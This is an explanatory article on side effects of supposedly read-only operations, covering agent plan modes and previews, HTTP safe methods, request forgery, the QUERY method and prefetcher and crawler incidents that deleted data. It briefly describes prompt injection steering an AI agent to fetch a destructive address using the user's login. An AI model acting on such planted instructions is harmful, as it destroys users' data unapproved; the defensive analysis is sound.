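# Side effects of read-only operations and why previews miss them

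## What "read-only" means and how previews depend on it

A read-only operation retrieves information from a computer system without changing the system. Loading a web page, listing the files in a folder and looking up a customer in a database are usually considered read-only. Programmers treat such operations as harmless, so their programs repeat them freely, run them ahead of time and seldom ask permission. But many operations labeled read-only also have side effects. Fetching a link can delete a record, opening a message can notify its sender, and checking the status of a code project can run a program hidden in it. An operation is nominally read-only if its name, type or documentation presents it as only retrieving information, whatever it actually does.

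A side effect is anything an operation changes, uses up, reveals or triggers besides returning its answer. It may be welcome, and a developer may well have put it there on purpose.

Side effects of reads are a particular problem when someone relies on a preview, which is a description of what a plan would do, produced before anyone carries it out. A dry run is a preview made by running the real program in a mode meant to change nothing. A person uses the preview to decide whether to go ahead with the plan.

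Previews matter a good deal for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools, often without a person approving each call. In a tool call, the agent asks a program to carry out a named operation with given arguments, such as a weather lookup for Oslo. Many agents get their tools from servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent choosing a tool sees the tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a description in ordinary language, but not its code. The agent therefore has to take it on trust that a tool only reads.

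Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for instructions. On its blog, the Model Context Protocol project names web pages, emails and calendar events as places where an attacker can plant such text. The attacker can use a planted instruction to choose what the agent reads next, and if reads run without review, nobody checks that choice.

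### How a preview uses reads

In a typical preview, the software sorts the operations in a plan into reads and writes, runs the reads to learn the current state, and lists the writes for a person to approve.

Engineers use HashiCorp's program Terraform to set up servers and other infrastructure from a written configuration. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the planning step reads the current state of remote objects, compares it with the configuration, and proposes changes to make the two match. The changes wait for approval, but the reads happen without it, and they are real requests to live systems. Planning depends on these reads because nobody can list the records a plan would delete without first looking at them. An option lets the user skip part of this checking, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

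Coding agents offer a similar feature, usually called "plan mode". *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) studies such a mode for spreadsheets, in which the agent asks clarifying questions, presents a plan, and starts the task only after the user agrees. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design that gives the planning agent only read-only tools, so that it cannot attempt a write. The agent explores the code with those tools, and the user then approves the plan or asks for a revision.

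Commercial products differ slightly in which operations they restrict. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads run without a prompt and edits normally wait until the user approves the plan. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that the agent also runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to explore, and that a second model or the user usually reviews commands outside a built-in read-only set. xAI's *Plan Mode* (2026) describes a narrower restriction that blocks the edit tools. Reads, shell commands and MCP calls follow the current permission setting, and xAI warns that a shell command can still write to a file.

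*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes an explicit procedure for handling reads and writes differently, based on a mode that each tool declares. If a tool writes, the system first computes the expected change in state and assesses the risk, then suspends the call if the risk requires approval. If a tool reads, the system just returns the result. Pan and Hou justify this on the grounds that read tools "have no side effects and can be invoked speculatively", meaning before anyone knows whether the answer will be needed.

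Papers with different aims share this premise. *SPECMEM* (2026) aims to make agents faster by running read-only calls before the system has verified that they are the right ones, on the ground that a wrong guess only "wastes work". *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) is about security, yet it lets most reads skip the audit, because it assumes that a read planted by an attacker is harmless until a later call changes data or passes it on. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) is a rare dissent. It studies reads that remove a change the agent still needs to make, and notes that recent evaluations of side effects in tool use count reads "at most as wasted calls".

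If a read has a side effect, that effect takes place before the person has anything to approve, because the read runs while the software is still gathering information. The plan shown to the person lists only writes, so the effect is missing from it. Rejecting the plan does not undo the effect, and asking for a better plan may repeat it. Terraform, for instance, generates a new plan by default when the user moves from planning to applying, which runs the reads again.

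Terraform has components called data sources, which look up information that Terraform itself does not manage. HashiCorp's *Data Sources* tells developers that these components are "intended to have no side-effects". According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Only apply data resource for initial create*, Terraform relies on this when it works out dependencies, and a data source that breaks the rule can force the user to apply a configuration several times before it settles, if it settles at all. Stating the rule gives some protection, but the preview's reliability still depends on every developer following it.

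### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether other pages on a company wiki still refer to an outdated page, "old-notes", and then delete it. The agent is logged in with the user's account and communicates with the wiki over HTTP, the web's protocol. Each HTTP request includes a method, such as GET to request a page or DELETE to request its removal. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, classifies GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the client does not request any change on the server.

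The agent's plan has three calls. The second call's address comes from a link on the wiki's index page. The agent follows the link to see what the budget page contains, but it is the wiki's "delete" button for that page.

| Call | The preview treats it as | When it runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET /index | a read | before approval | adds a line to the server's log |
| GET /budget?do=delete | a read | before approval | removes the budget page; adds a log line |
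| DELETE /old-notes | a write | after approval | removes the old-notes page; adds a log line |

The preview shows the user one item, the removal of old-notes. Write P for the set of effects that the preview predicted and A for the set that actually occurred. If the user approves:

P = {old-notes removed}

A = {old-notes removed, budget removed, three log lines added}

The preview missed the effects that are in A but not in P, which are the loss of the budget page and the log lines. If the user refuses, the preview implies that nothing happens, so P is empty, but A still contains two log lines and the removal of the budget page from the wiki.

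The comparison follows one that Shi and colleagues use for single tools. They compare the effects a tool's description discloses with those its code produces, and they call any effect that the code produces but the description omits an undeclared side effect. For a whole plan, the test is whether A is contained in P.

A preview can also predict effects that the approved plan then fails to produce. If the link had pointed at old-notes instead, the page would have vanished during the preview, and the user would have approved a deletion that had already happened. Ordinary delay can have a similar result. HashiCorp advises users to recheck a plan before applying it because somebody else may have changed the system in the meantime.

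In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build this kind of comparison into the running system. Their motivating case is a database update that a person approved but that also left behind a notification nobody had approved. Their program, EffectMatch, collects the persistent changes an execution makes inside a controlled boundary and compares them with what the application approved, before it commits the changes or lets later steps proceed. This catches more than checking the action's name could, but it depends on containing the execution. A preview that sends its reads straight to live systems has no such boundary.

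### Four properties under one name

Part of the trouble is that "read-only" runs together several properties which usually, but not always, occur together:

- The operation does not change the data that the caller asked for.
- The operation changes nothing anywhere.
- The operation reveals nothing to others.
- The operation has no noticeable cost.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a weather tool. Its description presents it as a query, and it doesn't change the forecast. But the code also saves the city in a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The tool therefore passes the check most people would make first, even though it changes other data and discloses the user's interest in a place.

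Strictly speaking, a disclosure is also a change, because another party learns something. It is still worth treating separately, because comparing the user's files before and after the call would not reveal it.

Formal definitions tend to pick one of the four and leave the others open. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools into pure, read, write and destructive, and defines a read as a call that "reads state, changes nothing". That rules out changes anywhere, but it does not mention disclosure or cost. The MCP label readOnlyHint, which a server uses to declare that a tool does not modify its environment, has much the same scope. In the paper's scheme, only destructive calls need the user's confirmation.

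Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish writes from destructive calls by their consequences rather than their mechanism. Sending an email counts as destructive because it reaches people, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. By that reasoning, opening a message that notifies its sender should also count as destructive, because the notice reaches a person and can't be taken back. But it would be classified that way only if the developer who declared the tool's type knew about the notice.

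*Least-Privilege Auditing* does take disclosure into account. Its manual classification, based on tool descriptions, divides 69 tools from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection, into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read. The external read, which fetches a web page, stays under audit because the address can carry data out. If an agent requests an address that contains a password, whoever runs the server receives the password.

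### Five kinds of effect

The side effects of reads fall into five kinds, according to what the read does besides answering.

- Changing: in an example from Shi and colleagues, a tool for searching local files by name first opens the searched folder's permissions to every user of the machine.
- Revealing: in another of their examples, the file search uploads the user's query to a remote server.
- Using up: in the forum thread *Conditional run for data.external resource*, a Terraform user describes a lookup that works once and fails when anyone repeats it with the same argument.
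- Burdening: a contributor to the thread *Why does `-refresh=false` not disable refresh of data sources?* works out that giving 5 groups access to 500 code repositories, and 50 groups access to another 10, would cost 3,000 requests on every Terraform run, just to translate group names into identifiers.
- Executing code: Terraform's external data source obtains its answer by running a program named in the configuration, and HashiCorp's *External Data Source* warns that Terraform runs the program again each time it refreshes its state.

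One read can belong to several kinds at once, as the weather tool does. Changing, revealing, using up and burdening are outcomes, and executing code can lead to any of them. Executing code deserves its own entry because the outcome depends on whoever wrote the program and can't be guessed from the name of the read.

The kinds of side effect also differ in what happens when a read is repeated. If the first read deleted a page, an identical second read may do no further damage. If the first read used something up, the second fails, so a successful preview can cause the approved plan to fail. Burdens add up with every run.

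Not every effect belongs in a preview. Most web servers add a line to an access log for each request, and listing all of those lines would make it hard to spot the one deletion that mattered. A useful definition therefore has to exclude some effects. Shi and colleagues count undisclosed resource use only above a cost threshold, and an undisclosed flow of data only if the data are sensitive and the destination is external. They set no threshold for changes to persistent state, so on a strict reading even a log line would count.

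One threshold probably can't suit everybody, because the same effect matters differently to different people. A shopper has no reason to care about a line in a shop's access log, but it matters a great deal to an investigator who doesn't want the site's owner to learn of the visit, or to an operator whose log disk is nearly full. The weather tool's developer may want the saved queries to improve recommendations, while the user may prefer that they not be kept. So for any read, one has to ask which effects matter and to whom, and the person affected may never see the preview.

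## The HTTP promise that GET is safe, and how deployed services break it

In the wiki example, the preview deleted the budget page without approval because the request was a GET, which the HTTP standard classifies as safe. Browsers, search engines and caches rely on the same classification when they send requests that no user asked for. But the standard defines "safe" more narrowly than most people would guess, and some services don't meet even that definition.

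### Safe and idempotent methods

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) gives the current definitions. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9110 in its Request for Comments (RFC) series. HTTP requests act on resources. A resource is whatever an address identifies, such as a page or a customer record.

An HTTP method is safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so a client using it does not request or expect a change of state on the server. Reasonable use of it should also not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden. A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one.

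Let s be the state of the server and f(s) the state the client requests. A method is safe if f(s) = s for every s. It is idempotent if f(f(s)) = f(s) for every s, so that making the request twice has the same intended effect as making it once. Every safe method is therefore idempotent, but PUT and DELETE are idempotent and not safe.

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the official list of methods, which records whether each is safe and whether it is idempotent. A 2022 copy of IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) has 39 named methods. Of these, 8 are safe and all but 4 are idempotent. Most of the 39 belong to specialist extensions. The table gives the common ones, along with QUERY, which the IETF added in 2026.

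| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | the resource's current content | yes | yes |
| HEAD | the same as GET, without the content itself | yes | yes |
| OPTIONS | the ways of communicating with the resource | yes | yes |
| TRACE | an echo of the request, for testing | yes | yes |
| QUERY | the result of a query sent in the body of the request | yes | yes |
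| PUT | replacement of the content with what the client sends | no | yes |
| DELETE | removal of the resource | no | yes |
| PATCH | a partial change to the resource | no | no |
| POST | whatever processing the resource defines for the content sent | no | no |

Suppose an address book stores a contact at /contacts/7, with phone number 111 and no notes. The next table shows the record after a client sends a request once and after it repeats the request. Each row starts from the original record.

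| Request | After one request | After two |
|---|---|---|
| GET /contacts/7 | unchanged | unchanged |
| PUT /contacts/7, with the number 222 | the number is 222 | the number is 222 |
| DELETE /contacts/7 | the record is gone | the record is gone |
| POST /contacts/7, with the note "called back" | one note | two identical notes |

The difference matters when a connection drops before the answer arrives, because the client can't tell whether its request took effect. It can resend the PUT or the DELETE. The second DELETE may get an error because the record no longer exists, but it is still idempotent because the effect is the same. Resending the POST, however, might add a second note. Fielding and colleagues therefore advise clients not to repeat a POST automatically unless they can tell that a repeat is harmless, and they forbid proxies, which relay requests, from ever doing so.

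Fielding's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*, the 1999 version of the standard, points out that a sequence of requests may not be idempotent even if each request in it is. Suppose a client GETs a counter that stands at 5, adds one, and PUTs 6. Repeating the PUT alone leaves the counter at 6, but repeating the whole sequence raises it to 7. So an agent that restarts an interrupted plan from the beginning can do damage even if every call in the plan is idempotent.

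### Safety concerns what the client asks for

The function f describes only the client's request, and the server may do more in response. Fielding and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not stop a developer from attaching harmful behavior or side effects to a safe method. They write that what matters is that the client did not request the extra behavior and "cannot be held accountable for it".

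Under the HTTP specification, a request that adds a line to the access log still counts as safe, even though the log might fill its storage and bring the server down. When someone selects an advertisement on a web page, the resulting safe request often charges the advertiser's account.

The definition is written from the client's side. In a 2017 discussion on the IETF HTTP group's mailing list, Rose read the standard as leaving the judgment of safety to the client alone, presumably because a client can't know what a server is doing. Thomson (2012) had argued on the same list that a server that treats idempotent requests in a non-idempotent way must be prepared for the consequences, and that clients should not bear the responsibility for bad code.

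This seems right as a rule about blame, since only the server's developers know what their code does. But it is not much help to a preview, which has to predict effects. In the wiki example, under the standard, the wiki's developers are at fault rather than the agent, but the budget page is still gone.

The excuse also gets weaker as clients get better at interpreting addresses. A language model that looked at an address ending in "do=delete" before fetching it could usually tell that the request is likely to delete something, which a simple crawler can't do. The standard ties safety to the method and does not discuss clients that have reason to expect a side effect.

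Agents that sort requests by method rely on a distinction HTTP already makes between safe and unsafe methods. Fielding and colleagues explain that the distinction exists so that crawlers and prefetching can work "without fear of causing harm". They also recommend that browsers and similar programs distinguish safe from unsafe methods when they present possible actions, so that the user learns of an unsafe action before the program requests it. An agent's preview does something close to this, and it works only as well as servers follow the distinction.

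### How the wording changed

Earlier versions of the standard phrased the rule as advice about what GET should mean. In RFC 1945 (1996), reproduced in Connected's *Safe Methods*, GET and HEAD "should never have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Connected's copy of RFC 2068 (1997) has the same wording. Fielding's version, RFC 2616 (1999), replaced "should never" with "SHOULD NOT", which in capitals is a defined IETF term that permits exceptions when someone has a good reason and has weighed the consequences.

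The main concession was there from the start, though this could look like a gradual retreat. All three versions state that nobody can ensure that a GET has no side effects on the server, and that some services treat such effects as a feature. They also say that users are not responsible for effects they did not ask for.

Fielding and Reschke (2014) rewrote the passage for RFC 7231, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*. They introduced the phrase "essentially read-only" and the examples of the log and the advertisement. They also gave resource owners a definite duty, which the three earlier passages lacked. RFC 9110 repeats their text almost word for word.

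Fielding and Reschke observe that web-based editing software commonly puts actions in addresses such as "page?do=delete", where the part after the question mark selects what happens. If the action is unsafe, the resource owner MUST disable it for requests that use a safe method. Otherwise, they warn, automated processes that send a GET to every link they find will cause side effects.

The requirement became stricter while the standard was being drafted. Thompson (2013) quoted a draft under which owners SHOULD NOT put actions into addresses unless they disabled any action inconsistent with the method. The final text, seven months later, no longer discourages such addresses but requires owners to disable the inconsistent actions.

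A wiki can easily comply by responding to a GET for the delete address with a confirmation form, so that only the form's button sends the POST that deletes the page. An agent that follows the delete link while exploring the wiki would then just receive the form. But the IETF can't enforce its standards, and a service that violates this one still works well for people who click only the links they mean to click.

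### Why services break the promise

Much of the trouble starts with HTML. Clicking a link sends a GET, while submitting a form can send a POST, as the software consultancy thoughtbot explains in an article on HTTP safety. A link cannot send a DELETE. A developer who wants the word "delete" beside every row of a list may still choose a link, because it takes one line, whereas a form takes more markup and usually looks like a button. The service then has to delete the row in response to a GET.

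The C++ Alliance's documentation notes that a browser uses GET for every image, stylesheet and script it loads, as well as for clicks, so a GET can reach a server without anyone having chosen to send it.

Web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, make the mistake easy to overlook. Many of them choose the function that handles a request by its address and leave the developer to check the method. In Django, a popular Python framework, that function receives requests of every method unless the developer restricts it. Spring's general-purpose routing annotation for Java behaves the same way. A developer may therefore write a deletion function for a form that sends POST, test it successfully with the form, and not notice that a GET to the same address also deletes the record.

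In other cases the developers chose GET deliberately. In some APIs (interfaces through which programs use a service), the address names the action and the method matters little. Telegram's API for chatbots has addresses ending in names such as "sendMessage" and "deleteMessage", and its documentation allows either GET or POST. The bookmarking service Pinboard uses GET throughout its original API, even for deleting a bookmark, though its documentation acknowledges that good practice would suggest other methods. Developers choose GET for convenience, because a programmer can try out such an API by typing an address into a browser.

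A service can name an action in an address and still keep GET safe. Restful Objects' *Action Invoke Resource*, part of an API specification, uses addresses that end in the name of an action followed by "invoke". It allows GET only for query-only actions, which modify no stored objects. The server can enforce this because its developers have declared which actions are query-only.

It is hard to tell how common state-changing GETs are. Pedro (2025), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, analyzed almost 2,000 public API definitions and found that three of every five operations are queries. That suggests how much of an ordinary API a client might call without asking permission, but not how many of those calls also change something. A published definition gives an operation's method and purpose, but the side effects are in code that outsiders usually can't see. The addresses that cause the most trouble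 may not appear in such a collection, since ordinary websites seldom publish definitions of their links. The available evidence comes mostly from accidents, such as those that followed the release of Google Web Accelerator in 2005.

### Request forgery

A state-changing GET can also let outsiders act in a user's name. When someone logs in to a site, the site stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser. The browser then sends the cookie with its requests to that site, which is how the site recognizes the user.

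Suppose a wiki user visits an attacker's page containing an image whose address is the wiki's delete link for the budget page. The browser tries to load the image by sending a GET to the wiki. If the browser attaches the user's cookie, the request looks like an ordinary one from a logged-in user, and the wiki deletes the budget page. The user sees at most a broken image. This is cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a page on another site causes a logged-in browser to send a request that the user did not intend.

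Using POST does not prevent forgery by itself, because a script on the attacker's page can submit a form to the wiki. The usual defense is a secret token that the site places in its own forms and checks on submission. The attacker's page can't read the token, so its forged form fails. But the web frameworks Django and Ruby on Rails check tokens only for unsafe methods and let GETs through, which is sensible if a GET changes nothing. A developer who deletes records by GET therefore loses this protection as well, probably without realizing it.

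A cookie setting called SameSite provides a second defense. If a site sets it to Lax, the browser withholds the cookie from most requests that another site starts, including image loads and form submissions by POST. Chrome treats cookies as Lax when the site has not chosen a setting. In the example, the image request would reach the wiki without a cookie, so the wiki would not delete anything.

Lax still lets the browser send the cookie, though, if the request uses a safe method and loads a new page into the whole tab. Without this exception, a person who followed a link from an email or a search result would arrive at the site logged out. The attacker can use the exception by replacing the image with a script that sends the whole tab to the delete address, or with a link that the user has some reason to click. Because the request is a GET that loads a page into the tab, the browser includes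 the cookie and the wiki deletes the budget page. The user is more likely to notice this attack than the earlier one, because the tab ends up on the wiki, but only after the page has been deleted.

The stricter setting, called Strict, closes this gap but causes the inconvenience that Lax avoids. Neither setting would do much to protect an AI agent that works in the user's own browser. If a prompt injection leads the agent to open the delete address directly, as a person would by typing it, no other site has started the request, so neither setting would make the browser withhold the cookie.

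### Reads sent as POST

Many services also make the opposite mistake and send reads as POST, even though HTTP does not define POST as safe. They do this mostly for practical reasons. A GET request has to carry its whole query in the address, and *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) lists the problems this causes for long queries. The client often can't know how long an address may be, because the request passes through many separate systems. The HTTP standard recommends support for at least 8,000 bytes but does not require it. Encoding complicated data into an address is also inefficient. Finally, addresses are more likely than request bodies to end up in logs and bookmarks, which is a problem if the query contains private information.

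Putting the query in the body of a GET request is an unreliable solution. Fielding and colleagues define no general meaning for such a body, and warn that some software may reject the request as a possible attack.

So developers turn to POST. Pedro notes that Microsoft recommends it for long queries in OData, its convention for data APIs. According to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026), the search engine Elasticsearch and the query language GraphQL also send complex reads this way. GraphQL clients typically send both reads and changes as POSTs to a single address, and only the body shows which is which. The language's original specification did not define a means of transport. GraphQL (2026) announced the first release of a companion specification for HTTP in November 2026, eleven years after the language itself, and conceded that the lack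 of one had made it harder to work with other HTTP tools.

For a preview, a read sent as POST is a safer error than a write sent as GET, but a preview that holds back every POST has to stop at each search sent that way and can't plan the steps that depend on the results. A developer will probably respond by exempting certain addresses, which means trusting someone's claim that those addresses only read. Tools that label operations by their HTTP method mislabel both kinds of request.

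*The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) was an early attempt to fix this. The server would add a field called "Safe" to its reply to tell the client that it could safely repeat the request. This would have helped browsers when a user reloaded the results of a search form. It could not have helped a preview of an unsent request, because the field arrived only with the reply. The IETF now classes the proposal as historic.

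### The QUERY method

The QUERY method identifies a request as safe in the request itself. The client sends its question in the body, as with POST, but QUERY is safe and idempotent by definition, so programs can repeat the request after a failure and caches can store the answer. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) was published as RFC 10008 on June 15, 2026, according to its IETF page. According to InfoQ, QUERY is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010.

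QUERY's promise of safety has the same limits as GET's. Reschke and colleagues define QUERY as safe "with regard to the target resource", and note that the server may still create other resources while answering. For example, it might store the result at a new address so that the client can fetch it again later. If the query was about something confidential, a copy of the answer now exists at that address. Under the specification, servers should keep sensitive details out of the address itself.

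QUERY is harder to forge than GET. Before a page on one site can send a QUERY to a server on another, the browser must send a "preflight" request to check whether the server accepts such requests. An attacker's page can trigger a GET, or an ordinary form POST, without this step. But QUERY doesn't fix existing links that delete things, because clicking a link still sends a GET.

Support for QUERY is patchy so far. Ruby on Rails merged it on August 14, 2026, for version 8.2. Medeiros (2026), in *Rails 8.2*, tried it in a small application and found that requests reached the right code, but that Rails could interpret only JSON bodies and did not enforce the rule that a QUERY must declare its body's format. Foojay, a site for Java developers, reports that the Java server Tomcat merged support on July 1 for version 12, while support in Jetty, another Java server, was still awaiting approval. Symfony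 (2026), which makes a PHP framework, announced in late November that its HTTP client can cache responses to QUERY requests.

Browser interfaces, caches and web application firewalls are further behind, according to Foojay. It sees the main obstacle as the large amount of installed software that assumes a fixed set of methods. InfoQ expects adoption to take years, as it did with PATCH.

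## Prefetchers and crawlers that followed destructive links

Crawlers and prefetchers both follow links that nobody has clicked. Search engines use crawlers to go from link to link and collect pages for the index. Prefetchers request pages that a user may want next, so that those pages load faster if the user clicks. Both rely on GET requests being safe, as the HTTP standard specifies, and both have destroyed people's data.

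### Google Web Accelerator

Google released a test version of Google Web Accelerator on May 4, 2005. Tao of Mac's *Google/Web Accelerator* describes it as a local proxy, a program on the user's computer that relayed the browser's requests. It sped up browsing partly by keeping copies of pages on Google's servers and by prefetching. According to Search Engine Watch's *New Google Software Attempts to Speed Up Your Web Browsing Experience*, an algorithm chose what to prefetch based on factors that included mouse movements and overall traffic to sites.

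Crawlers had followed links for years, but they visited sites without logging in. Ascher.ca's *google web accelerator vs rails* (2005) explained that the accelerator worked through the user's browser, so it acted as the logged-in user. It could therefore reach administrative links that a login had kept away from crawlers.

The software company 37signals had launched Backpack, a personal organizer, that same week. On May 5 the company investigated reports that users' Backpack pages were "disappearing". Its president, Jason Fried, explained the cause the next day in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise. When a user opened a page with a "delete this" link, the accelerator requested the link's address in advance. The server received a GET request from a logged-in user and carried out the deletion.

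Many sites protected such links with an "Are you sure?" JavaScript dialog. The browser runs that script when somebody clicks the link, and cancels the request if the person says no. The accelerator took the address from the page and requested it directly, without a click, so the dialog never appeared, and the server had no check of its own.

Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few 37signals customers had also complained of deleted accounts. Mike Rumble, a British programmer, told Hicks that he couldn't stay logged in to his webmail, apparently because the accelerator kept prefetching the sign-out link.

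### Google's limits on prefetching

Google tried to avoid prefetching links that triggered actions. That October, *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005) quoted a company statement that the program did not prefetch encrypted pages or addresses containing a question mark. Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web products, had described the question-mark rule to Hicks in May. She expected that a link that deleted something would normally contain a question mark.

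The rule depended on how a site's developers wrote their addresses. A wiki could use either of these for the same action:

- /budget?do=delete, which the accelerator would skip
- /budget/delete, which it might fetch

One commenter on Signal v. Noise could not reproduce the deletions with a test copy of a database tool, and guessed that only sites with the second style of address were affected. That would explain why several people could not reproduce a problem others had seen. But another commenter reported that the accelerator did fetch addresses with question marks, so it is unclear how consistently Google applied the rule. Mayer conceded that the assumption behind the rule might be wrong, in which case Google would have to redesign the algorithm.

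Fried's post contains no server logs, and a commenter suggested that strangers might have clicked the delete links on other users' pages. Google had confirmed that, on as many as five sites, the accelerator was showing people pages stored under other users' names. However, Mayer told Hicks that people who saw these pages did not have the cookies needed to act as the other user. If that is correct, prefetching remains the better explanation.

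### The return in October 2005

Google soon stopped offering the program for download, then brought it back in October. In the meantime, sites could block its prefetch requests, which carried the header "X-moz: prefetch", a labeled line of information about the request. Fried had advised developers to refuse any request with that header.

On October 25, David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals, who created Ruby on Rails, complained on dhh.dk that the new version of the accelerator no longer sent the header, so sites could not block it. The next day he posted a reply from Google's product manager, Othman Laraki, who said that a bug had caused one of several types of prefetch to omit the header and that Google was already distributing a fix. The defense had failed because it relied on the accelerator to send the header with every prefetch.

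Rails now offered better protection. Developers could add an option to a link so that a script turned the click into a POST. The link still sent a GET if the browser did not run scripts, so this option alone would not have stopped the accelerator. Developers could also declare that a deletion function accepted only POST. The server enforced this rule, so it worked whatever the client did.

Google discontinued the accelerator in 2008.

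### Who was at fault?

Many developers blamed the sites. Mark Nottingham, who later co-edited the current HTTP standard, commented on Signal v. Noise that a properly designed application would have no problem with the accelerator. Another commenter, Bill de hÓra, argued that applications that the accelerator could break probably had security flaws anyway. Fried acknowledged to Hicks that functions such as deletion should technically use buttons rather than links.

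Others replied that the standard of the time used only "SHOULD NOT", which permits exceptions. In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) argued that putting delete links behind a login was an acceptable compromise. Heinemeier Hansson made the same argument on Signal v. Noise, describing logged-in areas as having been safe from crawlers.

This is a fair reading of the words, but it does little to justify what the sites did, because developers also have to weigh the consequences before they make an exception. One consequence was request forgery, which exploits the user's login. Commenters pointed this out to Willison, who changed his mind and added that developers who had not considered security or prefetching proxies "haven't been thinking hard enough". Requiring a login was therefore a poor reason for an exception even before Google released anything.

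Bicking, in *Breaking the Web We Have*, cared less about the standard's wording. Bicking argued that HTML had pushed developers into using GET for actions, as everyone who built web applications knew, and that if the accelerator broke sites that had worked before, the accelerator was broken. Bicking contrasted it with Mozilla's browser, which prefetched little beyond the links that a site had marked for prefetching.

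Bicking's argument shows that Google could have foreseen the damage and that a more cautious design was available. Google's rule of skipping links with question marks supports this, since there would have been little reason for it if every GET were harmless. The sites still needed fixing, because other software would follow their links sooner or later and Google could not repair the sites itself. But Google should not have tested for the problem on users' data.

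Fixing the sites would not have solved every problem, either. *Google at it again* (Bicking, 2005) gives the example of webmail that marks a message as read when the user opens it. Opening a message is naturally a GET, but the user wants it marked only after actually reading it. Moving the action to POST doesn't fit well. The server has to distinguish a person's request from a prefetcher's.

Prefetching also burdened sites that followed the standard. ilia.ws' *google web accelerator and the dangers of prefetching* gives an example in which a visitor uses 2 pages while the browser downloads 80, or about 3.2 megabytes. Gruber (2005) complained that the extra requests would also ruin sites' visitor statistics.

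### Search crawlers that deleted content

Similar accidents had happened with crawlers on sites that had no working login. The evidence for them varies a lot in quality.

The best-documented cases involve MythWeb, a web interface for MythTV, which records television on a home computer. QuimaxW (2009), in *Mythweb...beware the googlebot*, reported that Google's crawler had deleted every recording on a server, and posted a log line showing a GET request for an address containing "delete=yes" from a client that identified itself as Googlebot. Any client can use that name, and one reader suspected an impostor, but another looked up the client's IP address and found that it belonged to googlebot.com. The deletion address contained a question mark, so the accelerator's rule would have protected this server, but the crawler evidently had no such rule.

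Two earlier reports from MythTV users are similar. Chubak (2006), in *Google ate my recordings*, had opened a home server to the internet to share a video of a child's first birthday. The recordings vanished the next day, and the access logs showed Googlebot following the delete links. Chubak had expected the "Are you sure?" dialogs to stop it. Drescher (2006), in *visit from googlebot*, quotes another user who had much the same experience a few weeks before. According to MythTV's *MythWeb* (2008), the developers eventually made the software lock itself when it detects a bot, partly to prevent the loss of recordings, because so many installations were open to the public.

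A login would have kept the crawler out, but Peter warned in *visit from googlebot* that forged requests might still delete recordings through a logged-in user's browser.

The most famous case, the "Spider of Doom", rests on weaker evidence. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of bad programming, published it in 2006. A company had built a content management system for a large government website. Six days after the launch all the content vanished, and the address responsible belonged to googlebot.com. An employee had copied text from one page to another, including an "edit" link, which gave the crawler a way in. The login check failed in two ways:

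- The server turned visitors away only if a cookie said that they were not logged on, and the crawler sent no cookies.
- A script was supposed to redirect such visitors, and the crawler did not run scripts.

The crawler then followed the "Delete Page" links. Developers restored the site from an old backup, and management told the client never to copy text between pages again.

This story is better treated as an illustration than as an established incident. The mechanism is plausible, since sites did make both mistakes, but the account is second-hand and includes neither logs nor the name of the site. Search Engine Roundtable's *GoogleBot Deletes All Of Webmasters Content; Site Owner's Fault* repeated the story and added assumptions but no evidence. A Hacker News reader later linked to a 2004 blog post that seemed to tell the same story with different names.

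ImperialViolet (2005), the blog of a Google employee, describes an early wiki with a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of each page. Google's crawler followed the links and deleted the site. The owner wrote to Google asking for the website back, and the employee believed that Google had recovered the pages from its crawl data. The account comes from inside the company, but it is a recollection that doesn't name the site or say when this happened.

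Some other reports are little more than guesses or memories. Bentley (2004), in *Wiki invasions*, agreed with a colleague who suspected Googlebot of triggering a wiki's "revert" links, but neither offered logs. Commenters on dhh.dk's *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall* remembered crawlers doing this to Instiki, another wiki program. A reader commenting under The Daily WTF's *Best of 2006* blamed the AltaVista search engine's crawler for deleting a demonstration site's files in 1998.

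### How browsers load pages early today

Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalled that prefetching was a major research topic in the late 1990s and that specialists had decided it wasn't worth the overhead for ordinary proxies. Nottingham thought prefetching made more sense when coordinated with the publisher of the pages. Browsers have since moved in that direction.

Browsers now load pages early in two ways. In prefetching, the browser sends one GET request and stores the page's text without running its scripts. In prerendering, the browser loads the whole page into an invisible tab, including images and most scripts. *Speculation Rules API*, a page in MDN's widely used reference for web developers, describes how a site can request either one by supplying "speculation rules", which list the links that the browser may load early and those that it must leave alone. Some major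 browsers do not support these rules yet.

MDN warns against prefetching URLs that sign the user out, change the language, add an item to a cart or send a one-time code by text message. Prefetching can also use up one of a reader's free monthly articles. With prerendering, a page's scripts may also count a visit or an ad view that never happened.

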